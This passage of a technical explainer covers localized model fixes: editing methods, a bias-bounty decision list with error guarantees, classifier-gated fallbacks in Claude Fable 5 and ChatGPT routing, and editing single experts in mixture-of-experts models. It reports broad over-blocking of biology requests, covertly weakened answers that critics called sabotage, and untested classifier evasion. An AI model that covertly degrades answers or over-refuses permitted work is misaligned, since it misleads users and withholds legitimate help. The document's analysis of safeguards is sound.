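The figures are the shares of questions answered correctly. INLAY never changes the model's weights, but accuracy on the facts that should stay the same fell by more than half on both models because its gate fired on questions about the same subject as the fix but a different fact. WISE's results suggest that its gate fired on nearly everything about the subject in GPT-J and on almost nothing in Qwen. Putting the fact in the prompt did best overall here, but on CounterFact it preserved fewer than half of the neighbouring answers.

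These errors can go undetected on popular benchmarks. Singh took 1,689 questions from three editing datasets and tried every action the system could take on each one. Leaving the stored edits unused was never the only correct choice, so a gate that always fired would have lost nothing. When Singh deleted the relevant edit for half the questions, the best possible gate beat a fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points. This criticism applies only to scores on the edited questions. Many benchmarks also include separate locality questions, which test whether a gate stays off, but these are often too easy to expose errors such as INLAY's.

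### A decision list with a guarantee

One gated method comes with a proof, for models whose errors are easy to score. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022) designed it in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* for competitions that reward outsiders for finding groups on which a model does badly. A participant submits a pair (g, h), where g tests for membership in the group and h is a model that does better than the original on that group. Requiring a better model rules out groups on which the task is simply hard.

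The organisers check each pair (g, h) on labelled examples that participants have not seen. They calculate the reduction in the model's overall error by multiplying the group's share of the data by the reduction in its error rate. If the overall reduction is at least ¾ε, where ε is a margin they choose in advance, they add the pair to the current model as a gated fix, so that h answers where g fires and the current model answers the rest.

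Repeated updates produce a decision list. The system runs the newest group test first and moves down the list until the input matches one. With high probability, each accepted pair reduces overall error by at least ε/2, so there can be at most 2/ε updates.

Where groups overlap, the newer update takes precedence and can undo an earlier one. Suppose the pharmacy first accepts a pair for children's doses and then one for questions in Spanish. The Spanish model is better on Spanish questions as a whole but poor on children's doses. The table shows the number of errors in 1,000 questions.

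| Questions | Number | Original model, f₀ | After the children's update, f₁ | After the Spanish update, f₂ | After the repair, f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's doses, in Spanish | 100 | 40 | 5 | 30 | 5 |
| Children's doses, in English | 100 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Other questions, in Spanish | 200 | 60 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Other questions, in English | 600 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 100 | 75 | 50 |

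The Spanish update lowers total errors from 100 to 75, but the error rate on children's doses rises from 5% to 17.5%. To catch this, the algorithm compares the new model with every earlier version on every earlier group. f₁ made 25 fewer errors on children's doses, so the algorithm adds a rule at the top of the list that sends those questions to f₁. The rule needs only a pointer to an earlier position in the list, not a second copy of the model. The error rate is then 5% for both groups. If a repair harmed another group, the algorithm would repeat the comparison and add another pointer.

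Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every later version satisfies the following for each accepted group:

error on the group ≤ lowest error of any earlier version on the group + ε / (the group's share of the data)

The last term makes the guarantee weak for small groups. With ε = 0.01, the error on a group that makes up 20% of the data can rise by up to 5 percentage points. For a group that makes up 2%, such as children's doses in the original pharmacy example, it can rise by up to 50 points, so the guarantee is almost useless. Limiting the rise to 5 points for that group would require ε = 0.001.

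A smaller ε requires far more data. To handle up to U submissions with a failure probability of at most δ, the proof needs this many labelled examples:

n ≥ 65 ln(2(U + 8/ε³)/δ) / ε³

For 1,000 submissions and δ = 0.05, the formula requires a test set of about 1.3 billion examples when ε = 0.01 and 1.7 trillion when ε = 0.001. The number of submissions has little effect on the required size because it appears inside the logarithm. The formula covers the worst case, and a much smaller test set may work well in practice, but the proof would no longer apply.

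The examples must also come from the same population as the inputs the model will receive. If hardly any are in Spanish, the organisers cannot detect a failure on Spanish questions or verify a fix for it.

The guarantee limits error rates, so individual answers can still change. It also protects only groups that someone has submitted. If nobody had submitted children's doses, the algorithm would have accepted the Spanish update and left the extra errors in place.

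The group test, g, has to work from the input alone. This is easy with the census records that Globus-Harris and colleagues used in their experiments, because a program can read a person's age from a column. A chatbot's input has no column for "asks about a child's dose", so g would have to be a keyword search or a trained classifier. The guarantee would then cover only the questions that g flags. If a parent asked how much syrup to give "my little one", g might miss the question and leave it to the old model, which would not violate the guarantee.

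## Sending flagged requests to a different model

A gate can also choose between two complete models. Anthropic and OpenAI both use a classifier in their chatbots to check each request and send the ones it flags to a different model. The developer does not have to train a correction, but needs a second model that is safer on those requests. The main example here is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, because the company has explained where it drew the boundary and why it later moved it.

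### How Fable 5 divides requests

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it judged that the model's skills in hacking and research biology could help people cause serious harm. It therefore added classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic considers this much better for users than a refusal.

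Anthropic also gave a small group of security organisations Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5 in sessions with no fallback. The classifiers don't change the main model's weights, so they avoid the side effects of weight edits and fine-tuning.

Anthropic estimated that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. That is an average over all users, and a biologist could have had one in nearly every session. Long sessions are also more likely to include a fallback, because each request is another chance for a false alarm. If the classifiers wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, independently each time, an AI agent that made 500 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm.

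A fallback can also affect requests that no classifier flagged. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user switches back, so later questions on other subjects go to the weaker model too. Switching back may not help, because the flagged message is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memories, so a user can trigger them without typing anything unusual.

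Developers who build on Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves, or flagged requests get no answer. If the pharmacy had built its chatbot on Fable 5 in June and skipped this step, some parents who asked about a child's dose might have received no reply.

Fallbacks also make the model harder to test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log event, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

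### The safety margin

A classifier is seldom certain, so the developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the gate fires. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and B the cost of diverting a harmless one. Diverting the request is the cheaper choice on average when:

p × M > (1 − p) × B, which means p > B / (B + M)

If missing a harmful request is 999 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the gate should flag any request whose probability of being harmful, p, is above 0.1%. A request at that threshold is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them reduces B, the harm done by flagging a harmless request. If a weaker answer is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.02%.

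Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives similar reasoning but does not quantify these drawbacks. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these requests the safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmless requests but misses fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The alternative was to delay the release for everyone, including programmers, by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. A broad region is also easier to recognise, since a classifier can tell that a question is about biology more reliably than it can tell whether the answer would help someone make a weapon.

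This was a reasonable choice for a launch. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so they were no worse off than before, although they could not use the new model for their work.

A second check can reduce false alarms. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a two-stage gate on Claude Opus 5, a later model. A probe reads the model's hidden states on every request and passes anything it flags to a second stage. Suppose the probe flags 95% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage confirms 98% of the harmful requests it receives and 10% of the harmless ones. The gate then catches 93% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the probe alone, but diverts only 0.5% of harmless ones, a tenth as many as the probe flags.

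### Moving the biology boundary

In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology region. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology now usually reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

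The update followed many complaints. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task.

The 85% figure does not measure how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still "generally" flags harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives the same figure for harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim than an 85% fall in all biology fallbacks.

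Moving one boundary can have very different effects on different products, because it does nothing about fallbacks on other subjects:

fall in total fallbacks = fall in biology fallbacks × biology's share of all fallbacks

The table uses invented figures for two products that each start with 500 fallbacks.

| Product | Biology fallbacks before | Biology fallbacks after | Other fallbacks | Fall in total |
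|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 400 | 60 | 100 | 68% |
| Coding tool | 40 | 6 | 460 | 7% |

Both products get the same classifier, but the coding tool's users would hardly notice the change. The 85% can also vary between products. A laboratory that asks mainly about toxicology would see little improvement, because most of its questions are still inside the region.

For programmers, the cybersecurity boundary matters more. At the end of June, Anthropic introduced a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. With Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic said users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards. Part of this reduction came from a policy change rather than from the classifier making fewer mistakes. Anthropic allows Fable 5.1 to look for software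 vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them, so some requests that used to go to a different model no longer do.

No classifier can separate all harmful biology requests from harmless ones by their text. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same question. Anthropic therefore considers who is asking, and lets organisations that do biomedical or security research apply for access to Mythos, which has looser safeguards for their field. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that, as of November, Fable and Mythos are still the same underlying model.

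### Safeguards that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another restriction, on requests about developing frontier language models. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its safety document for the model, that users would not see these safeguards and that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model. In the passage Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it would instead make Fable 5's own answers less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's hidden states or using a light form of fine-tuning.

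Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguards could weaken up to 30% of their answers.

Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden limits "appalling", and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else who tried to do the same.

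Hiding a safeguard also makes its mistakes harder for users to notice. A researcher who received a weakened answer to a harmless question might blame the model or the question, and would have no reason to report a false alarm. Anthropic would then have less information to help it correct the gate.

The day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8, and users would be told each time. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to build because users can probe them, so they have to be robust. Anthropic had chosen hidden safeguards because it could target them more narrowly and release the model quickly with few false alarms. It now considered this the wrong trade-off, because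 users should know which safeguards exist and why.

Anthropic told Goldman that the decision might mean more false positives for users while it refined the classifiers. The decision also did not resolve Howard's objection, because Anthropic still restricts the same kind of work. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

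OpenAI uses a gate to send people to a model that it expects to do better. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025), OpenAI said it would soon route some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through a problem before it answers. The switch would happen whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI had found in tests that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A false alarm should therefore harm the quality of an answer less than a fallback from Fable 5 would, although it still overrides the user's choice.

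Some GPT-4o users objected strongly when the tests began. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model message by message, that each switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. A switch therefore affects less of the conversation than in Claude's apps, where the conversation stays on the weaker model, but Claude's users see a notice without having to ask.

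Some risks become clear only over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes updates for detecting subtle or changing signs of risk over time.

With advice from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI also trained the default model to recognise distress and guide people towards professional help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour the company wanted. Such training can help people whose distress a router would miss, but it can also alter answers in ordinary conversations, which the reported figure does not measure.

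### The capability is still in the model

Fable 5 still has every dangerous skill that its classifiers guard, so it can fully help with a harmful request that they miss. A developer could avoid this by removing the skill from the weights. In Anthropic's launch tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks, but the tests did not include deliberate attempts to evade them, which every public system of this kind will face.

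Also, a fallback protects the public only if the second model is much less dangerous than the first. As Anthropic's weaker models improve, they need their own gates. Opus 5 already sends some cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8.

When the gate flags a harmless request, the user gets a weaker answer and may pay extra for it. Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before Fable 5 writes anything, including those flagged for biology, and charges separately for the Opus answer. It says it bills these requests to disrupt coordinated attacks, and only in the categories with the lowest false-positive rates.

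When the gate misses a harmful request, it can harm people who have never used the product and who are less likely to know the gate failed than users who get false alarms. Customers complain about false alarms, but someone who gets help with an attack has reason to keep quiet, so a developer that relies on feedback will mostly hear reasons to narrow the flagged region. At launch, Anthropic required 30-day storage of all Fable 5 traffic, partly to detect new kinds of attack and partly to find false alarms. This gave it evidence about both kinds of error but left users with less privacy.

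## Mixture-of-experts routing and edits to single experts

Some language models already contain gates. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in many of its layers with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Developers use this design because it lets a model store more without doing more arithmetic per token. Recent open models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba use it.

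Experts in a mixture-of-experts model rarely match subjects, so an engineer can rarely confine a fix to one subject by editing a single expert. If one expert out of 128 did handle questions about children's doses, an engineer could change it and leave the other 127 alone. Even then, a change to one layer can alter which experts the later layers select.

### The layer in formulas

Let u be the hidden state of one token as it enters an MoE layer with N experts. The router stores a list of numbers eₙ for each expert and computes a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in u:

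sₙ = eₙ · u

The K experts with the highest scores form the selected set S. The router turns their scores into weights that add up to 1:

gₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum covers the experts j in S

Every other expert has a weight of 0. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts produce:

v = Σ gₙ Eₙ(u)

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.9 and −1.0, and the router selects two. The first two get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The third contributes nothing, although its score is only 0.1 below the second's.

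| Model | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Share of tokens an average expert processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64 | 6 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |

Some models, including DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, also have one or two shared experts that process every token, so no gate would limit which tokens a patch to a shared expert affects.

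### The router divides tokens, not requests

All hidden states that lead to the same K experts form one region. Its sides are flat because each condition for selection compares two weighted sums. Apart from ties, these regions partition the hidden states at that layer. A layer that selects eight of 128 experts can have up to about 1.4 trillion regions, one for each possible set of eight.

The relevant region for a patch to one expert contains every hidden state for which the router selects that expert. The regions for different experts overlap because each hidden state belongs to K of them.

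The router also chooses again for every token at every layer, so no single expert answers a customer's question. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, so a 100-token question involves up to 4,800 separate choices. If an expert processed 6.25% of tokens and each choice were independent, it would process at least one of the 100 tokens 99.8% of the time. Real choices are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but an expert that processes a small share of tokens may still take part in most requests.

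Context also affects which experts a layer uses. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B the word "apple" in an everyday text and in a text about programming. The first layer used many of the same experts both times, but the overlap shrank in later layers. A later layer may therefore separate two meanings of a word that an early layer routes similarly.

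### Do experts match subjects?

A router with linear scores has to treat similar hidden states similarly. If E is the matrix that contains all the lists eₙ, then for two hidden states u and u′:

‖Eu − Eu′‖ ≤ ‖E‖ × ‖u − u′‖

Here ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch the difference between two hidden states. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version of this bound and confirm the pattern in five models. Two very different hidden states can also get the same experts, so an expert's region depends on how the model arranges its hidden states and can include inputs that have little in common.

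They also tested whether solutions to the same problem are routed to the same experts. They ran solutions written by 60 models to 30 competition maths problems through three MoE models, and compared which experts processed most of the tokens in each solution. These experts overlapped by about 60% for different models' solutions to the same problem, and by roughly the same amount for one model's solutions to different problems. The way a solution was written seems to have affected routing as much as the problem it solved.

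Routing on a prompt was also a poor guide to routing on the answer. In Ling-mini, another MoE model, pairs of prompts that differed in topic, style or language used nearly the same experts. Once the model began to answer, the overlap stayed high for some pairs and fell sharply for others. In the late layers of GPT-OSS-20B, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon used nearly identical experts while the model processed them, and the routing diverged only as it generated its answer. An engineer who chose which expert to patch based on the routing of customers' questions could easily choose the wrong one.

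A few experts receive a large share of the routing weight whatever the subject. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, which they grouped into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business. In each layer they highlight, two to five experts ranked near the top in almost every domain, a group the paper calls a standing committee. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight.

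They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of experts that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. If each set has eight experts and they share m:

J = m / (16 − m)

The average across pairs of domains in OLMoE was 0.87, which corresponds to about 7.5 shared experts out of 8.

This overlap may be unusually high because the team mostly recorded the routing of a question's last token, and multiple-choice questions tend to end in similar ways. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that committees reflect information that many hidden states share, possibly including the sentence structure that the test texts have in common.

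When Wang, Xu and colleagues blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, depending on the layer. They did not systematically compare this with blocking other equally busy experts, so part of the damage could come from removing any heavily used component. A committee expert is clearly a bad place for a local fix, because questions on every subject pass through it.

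### Many small subjects in one expert

The remaining experts might still be specialists. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) tested this in *RouterInterp* by using sparse autoencoders to break hidden states into features. For every expert in a layer, they found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would select it. They had a language model describe each feature and a program group the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. They then counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

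The features of an expert devoted to one subject should all fall into 1 cluster, while 20 features assigned at random would fall into about 16.6. The average was 11.3 clusters in GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded to both "medical conditions" and "electronic components", and another to both commands in the C programming language and "spices and herbs". Lasy and colleagues call these narrow subjects micro-domains and conclude that each expert handles a collection of unrelated ones.

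The two reference points are somewhat rough. An expert that specialized in medicine could have features for anatomy, diseases and surgery that fall into three of the 50 clusters, so a score above 1 does not rule out a broad specialism. The 16.6 figure assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, and the experts would then be closer to chance than they appear. The counts also come from a single layer of each model. Still, 11 clusters is far more than one would expect from an expert in medicine.

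Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training would produce such mixtures. The first is that subjects that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, whereas two related subjects would compete for it within the same text. The second is load balancing, which pushes the router to spread tokens evenly because it may otherwise send most of them to a few experts. If training balances the load over only a few texts at a time, it pushes the router to spread the tokens of a single medical article across all the experts.

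Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, show this effect directly. They trained small MoE models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, so they could tell how far each expert specialised in one language. When they balanced the load over one text at a time, experts could specialise only if the router used them unevenly. Balancing over more texts at once eased this conflict between specialisation and even use.

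The same team also tried assigning experts to languages by rule, with four of the 32 experts for each language. Forcing every token to follow the rule made the model predict text worse than letting the router learn freely. The best results came from forcing only about half of the tokens, those that a classifier could most confidently link to one language. Digits, punctuation and names appear in every language, so they don't naturally belong to any one language's experts. A strict partition of the experts by subject may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, even when a developer trains the model to have one.

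### Evidence for narrower roles

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), however, argue in *The Expert Strikes Back* that experts specialise in small tasks, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in subjects. They tested how well single units detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech, and found that units inside MoE experts did better than units in dense models. The difference was larger in models that select a smaller fraction of their experts.

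They also had a language model label hundreds of experts, based on the texts where each expert changed the hidden state most. To check the labels, they wrote new sentences that should activate a given expert. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should act on "the" and make "room" more likely. In tests of 30 OLMoE experts with 20 sentences each, the chosen expert was usually the largest contributor to the predicted word or among the eight largest.

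On sentences written for other experts, the router left the chosen expert out 80% of the time. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because OLMoE's router leaves an average expert out 87.5% of the time. The first result is evidence that the labels predict something about what an expert does.

The labels also scored well when a second model used them to predict which texts would activate an expert, with most F1 scores above 0.8. Lasy and colleagues point out that half of the texts in this test were positive examples, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67. In their own stricter test, 15% of the texts were positive, and always answering "yes" would score 0.26. The same labelling method averaged 0.38 on GPT-OSS-20B and 0.31 on OLMoE in that test.

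Both accounts can be partly right. Herbst and colleagues label an expert by the texts where it has the largest effect, and those texts may well share one task. But a patch changes the expert for every token it processes, including tokens outside its main task.

Neighbouring experts also process similar hidden states. In *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, Tian, Xu and Li (2026) compared the directions along which the hidden states sent to each expert vary. In six models, these directions differed between two experts about as much as they did within a single expert's region. The selected experts still fitted a token's hidden state better than other sets with a similar workload, so the experts were not interchangeable. But a failure is unlikely to be confined to one expert when several others process similar hidden states.

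The clearest evidence that one can control a model through a single expert comes from a specially designed model. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) rewrote the output of one expert that promoted place names. The probability of geographic words fell by 45.8% on prompts that called for them and did not change on control prompts, which is the kind of local effect an engineer would want from a patch. Blocking a different expert cut the probability of words about time by 33.7%.

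Ternovtsii and Bilak's models differ from the ones people use. They have 76 to 84 million parameters and were trained only on Wikipedia text. Each layer has 1,024 experts, and each expert reads one direction of the hidden state and writes along one other direction. An expert in an ordinary MoE model contains hundreds or thousands of such units.

Most of their models use a router that compares directions instead of computing linear scores, although a linear router allowed similar control. Even with experts this small, only about 15% were clear specialists, and 65% responded to a moderate mixture of concepts. Blocking the experts chosen for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router seldom selected them for the test prompts.

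### How far a patch to one expert reaches

Each expert has its own version of the weight matrix that editors change in a dense model, and it computes its own keys. If an engineer adds Δₙ to the matrix of expert n, the layer's output for a token x changes by:

gₙ(x) Δₙ kₙ(x)

Editing one expert does not change this layer's output for tokens that are not routed to it. For tokens that are, the effect depends on their keys and on the weight the router gives the expert.

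The leak formula for dense models therefore gains one factor. If x is the edited token and all keys have length 1, the smallest update to this one expert that makes the edit passes on this share of the change to another token x′:

[gₙ(x′) / gₙ(x)] × cos(kₙ(x), kₙ(x′))

Suppose the edited token gives the expert a weight of 0.2.

| Other token | Weight it gives the expert | Similarity of keys | Share of the change |
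|---|---|---|---|
| Does not select the expert | 0 | Any | 0% |
| Relies on it as much as the edited token | 0.2 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Relies on it more | 0.6 | 0.3 | 90% |
| Relies on it more, but has an unrelated key | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

The result in the third row is worse than in a dense model, where the same similarity would pass on 30% of the change. An expert with little influence on the edited token needs a large update, which then changes tokens that rely more on that expert too much.

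A patch for children's doses in the expert that serves medical conditions and electronic components would therefore be present when the model answers questions about either subject. The patch could change an answer about a capacitor if the expert's keys don't keep the two subjects apart. The keys may do so fairly well, since the argument that unrelated subjects can share an expert assumes little interference. But the router doesn't protect either subject from edits meant for the other, because it sends both to the same expert.

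Spreading the edit over all the selected experts avoids very large updates. If eight experts have equal weights and another token shares m of them, the smallest combined update gives that token m/8 of the change it would receive in a dense model with the same key similarity. For example, a token that shares four experts and has a similarity of 0.3 in each receives 15% of the edited token's change, compared with 30% in a dense model. This advantage holds only within the edited layer.

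### Routing drift

Editing one expert can change which experts later layers select, an effect called routing drift. The edit changes the hidden state from which later layers compute their router scores. If a layer's hidden state changes by δu, its score for expert n changes by eₙ · δu. Suppose the router selects eight experts, and the eighth scores 1.50 and the ninth 1.48. If the ninth's score rises by 0.03 relative to the eighth's, the ninth replaces the eighth. Its output is different, which changes the input to the next layer and may cause further swaps.

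Drift can even affect tokens that never used the edited expert, because attention carries information between tokens in the same text. Some swaps matter little, since the experts near the cut-off usually have the lowest weights. For example, a swap between experts with weights of 0.03 may hardly change the output.

Training can also alter routing more directly, by changing the router's own weights. *GRIP* (2026) describes how this can happen during unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model. The changed router may then select different experts for text that the model should still handle as before. Freezing the router prevents this, but routing can still drift when the router's inputs change.

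In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning changed routing substantially. The paper's method, ExpertCondenser, left routing almost intact, though it changed the experts' outputs more than other methods did. After training on general instructions without maths, a model tuned with ExpertCondenser kept more of its original maths ability than one tuned the ordinary way. The two methods differ in other ways, so stable routing may not fully explain this result.

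### MoEEdit

*MoEEdit* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an editor designed to prevent drift. For each expert, the editor removes every part of an update that would affect a preserved key, as AlphaEdit does for a dense model.

The program first runs the preservation set through the model and records the keys that each expert computes. For each expert, it finds the directions that these keys barely use and builds a projection Pₙ that keeps only those directions. It then restricts the expert's update to the form:

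Δₙ = Δ̂ₙ Pₙ

Since Pₙkₙ is approximately 0 for every preserved key, the expert's output on the preservation set stays almost the same. The next router therefore receives almost the same input and selects the same experts.

The program searches within these limits for updates that produce the new answers. Solving for all 128 experts at once would require far too much computation, so the program adjusts one expert at a time while holding the others fixed. It goes through the experts in random order, and six to ten passes are usually enough.

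Gu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits to Qwen3-30B-A3B in batches of 50. They compared MoEEdit with four methods designed for dense models: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning with a limit on the size of the change, AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA) and UnKE (an editor for free text). In the first three columns below, a prompt counts as a success if the model ranks the right answer above the wrong one. The right answer is the new one for edited prompts and paraphrases, and the original one for neighbouring prompts, which test specificity.

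| Method | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring prompts | Similarity of expert sets on untouched prompts, layers 11–20 | Experts unchanged, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 13.3% | 15.1% | 84.5% | 100% | 8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 80.7% | 64.0% | 41.4% | 24.7% | 3.2 |
| Limited fine-tuning | 82.4% | 22.8% | 71.5% | 48.8% | 5.2 |
| AdaLoRA | 51.9% | 49.8% | 48.1% | 16.4% | 2.3 |
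| UnKE | 89.3% | 82.9% | 48.2% | 49.9% | 5.3 |
| MoEEdit | 99.3% | 94.1% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 7.4 |

The last column converts the similarity into an approximate number of experts with the formula J = m / (16 − m). The number is approximate because the similarities are averages. For the routing measurements, MoEEdit changed layers 3 to 7 and the other methods changed only layer 7. Plain fine-tuning of a single layer therefore replaced about five of the eight experts that later layers used on unedited facts.

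Editing with MoEEdit lowered the model's specificity by 3.5 points. After plain fine-tuning, specificity was 41.4%, below the 50% expected from choosing between the two answers at random. On a second dataset, ZsRE, specificity is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers correctly. It was 40.9% before editing, 42.8% after MoEEdit and 2.2% after plain fine-tuning.

The projection accounts for only part of this stability. Without it, MoEEdit still had a similarity of 73.6% in layers 11–20, which means about 6.8 of 8 experts stayed the same. The projection raised that number by a little over half an expert. Most of the improvement over plain fine-tuning therefore came from the rest of the method, probably because it searches for small updates that produce the new values and spreads them over several layers.

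Stable routing did not guarantee that answers stayed the same. UnKE and limited fine-tuning had nearly equal routing similarity, but their specificity differed by 23 points. A token can go to the same experts as before and still receive a different output if the edit changed one of those experts. Routing drift also did not build up steadily with depth, since routing similarity under plain fine-tuning rose from 24.7% in layers 11–20 to 31.0% in layers 31–40.

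The results on GPT-OSS-20B were weaker. MoEEdit kept specificity at 81.1%, down from 84.5% before editing, but the edits carried over to only 44.1% of paraphrases, compared with 58.4% for plain fine-tuning. Old answers are easier to preserve when an edit has less effect beyond its exact wording.

These tests are also narrow. The untouched prompts came from the same dataset as the edits, and specificity on CounterFact compares the probabilities of two short answers. It would not detect that a model had become worse at writing a paragraph or had started to favour a third answer. Routing on a prompt can also differ from routing on the answer, so similar expert selection on short prompts does not show that routing stays stable over a long reply.

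*Routing-Aware Expert Calibration for Machine Unlearning in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026) found that a model may route the text it should forget and the text it should retain to different experts. The retained text then does little to protect the experts that unlearning changes. The paper's method, TRACE, gives more weight to retained tokens so that they reach the selected experts about as often as the text to be forgotten does.

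MoEEdit could have a similar weakness. If few prompts in the preservation set use an expert, the expert's recorded keys cover few directions, and the projection allows changes in almost all the others. The pharmacy would first have to discover which other micro-domains the expert serves, including any about electronics, and then have preservation prompts for them.

### A faster editor and less stable routing

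MoEEdit is slow because it collects new hidden states at each edited layer and works through the experts one by one. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a faster editor, MoTE. It stacks the matrices of all the experts in a layer into one three-dimensional array, or tensor. It then finds a limited set of patterns that the experts share and restricts the edit to combinations of them.

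This leaves far fewer numbers to calculate. MoTE solves the problem once, for the last edited layer, and applies scaled-down versions of the solution to the earlier layers. It also uses a projection for each expert, as MoEEdit does.

Maksimov and colleagues ran both editors on 1,000 CounterFact edits. Their scores for MoEEdit differ slightly from the original ones.

| Model | Editor | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Neighbouring prompts | Similarity of expert sets on untouched prompts, early layers | Time |
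|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoEEdit | 97.9% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 477 s |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoTE | 97.0% | 82.6% | 79.6% | 67.4% | 77 s |
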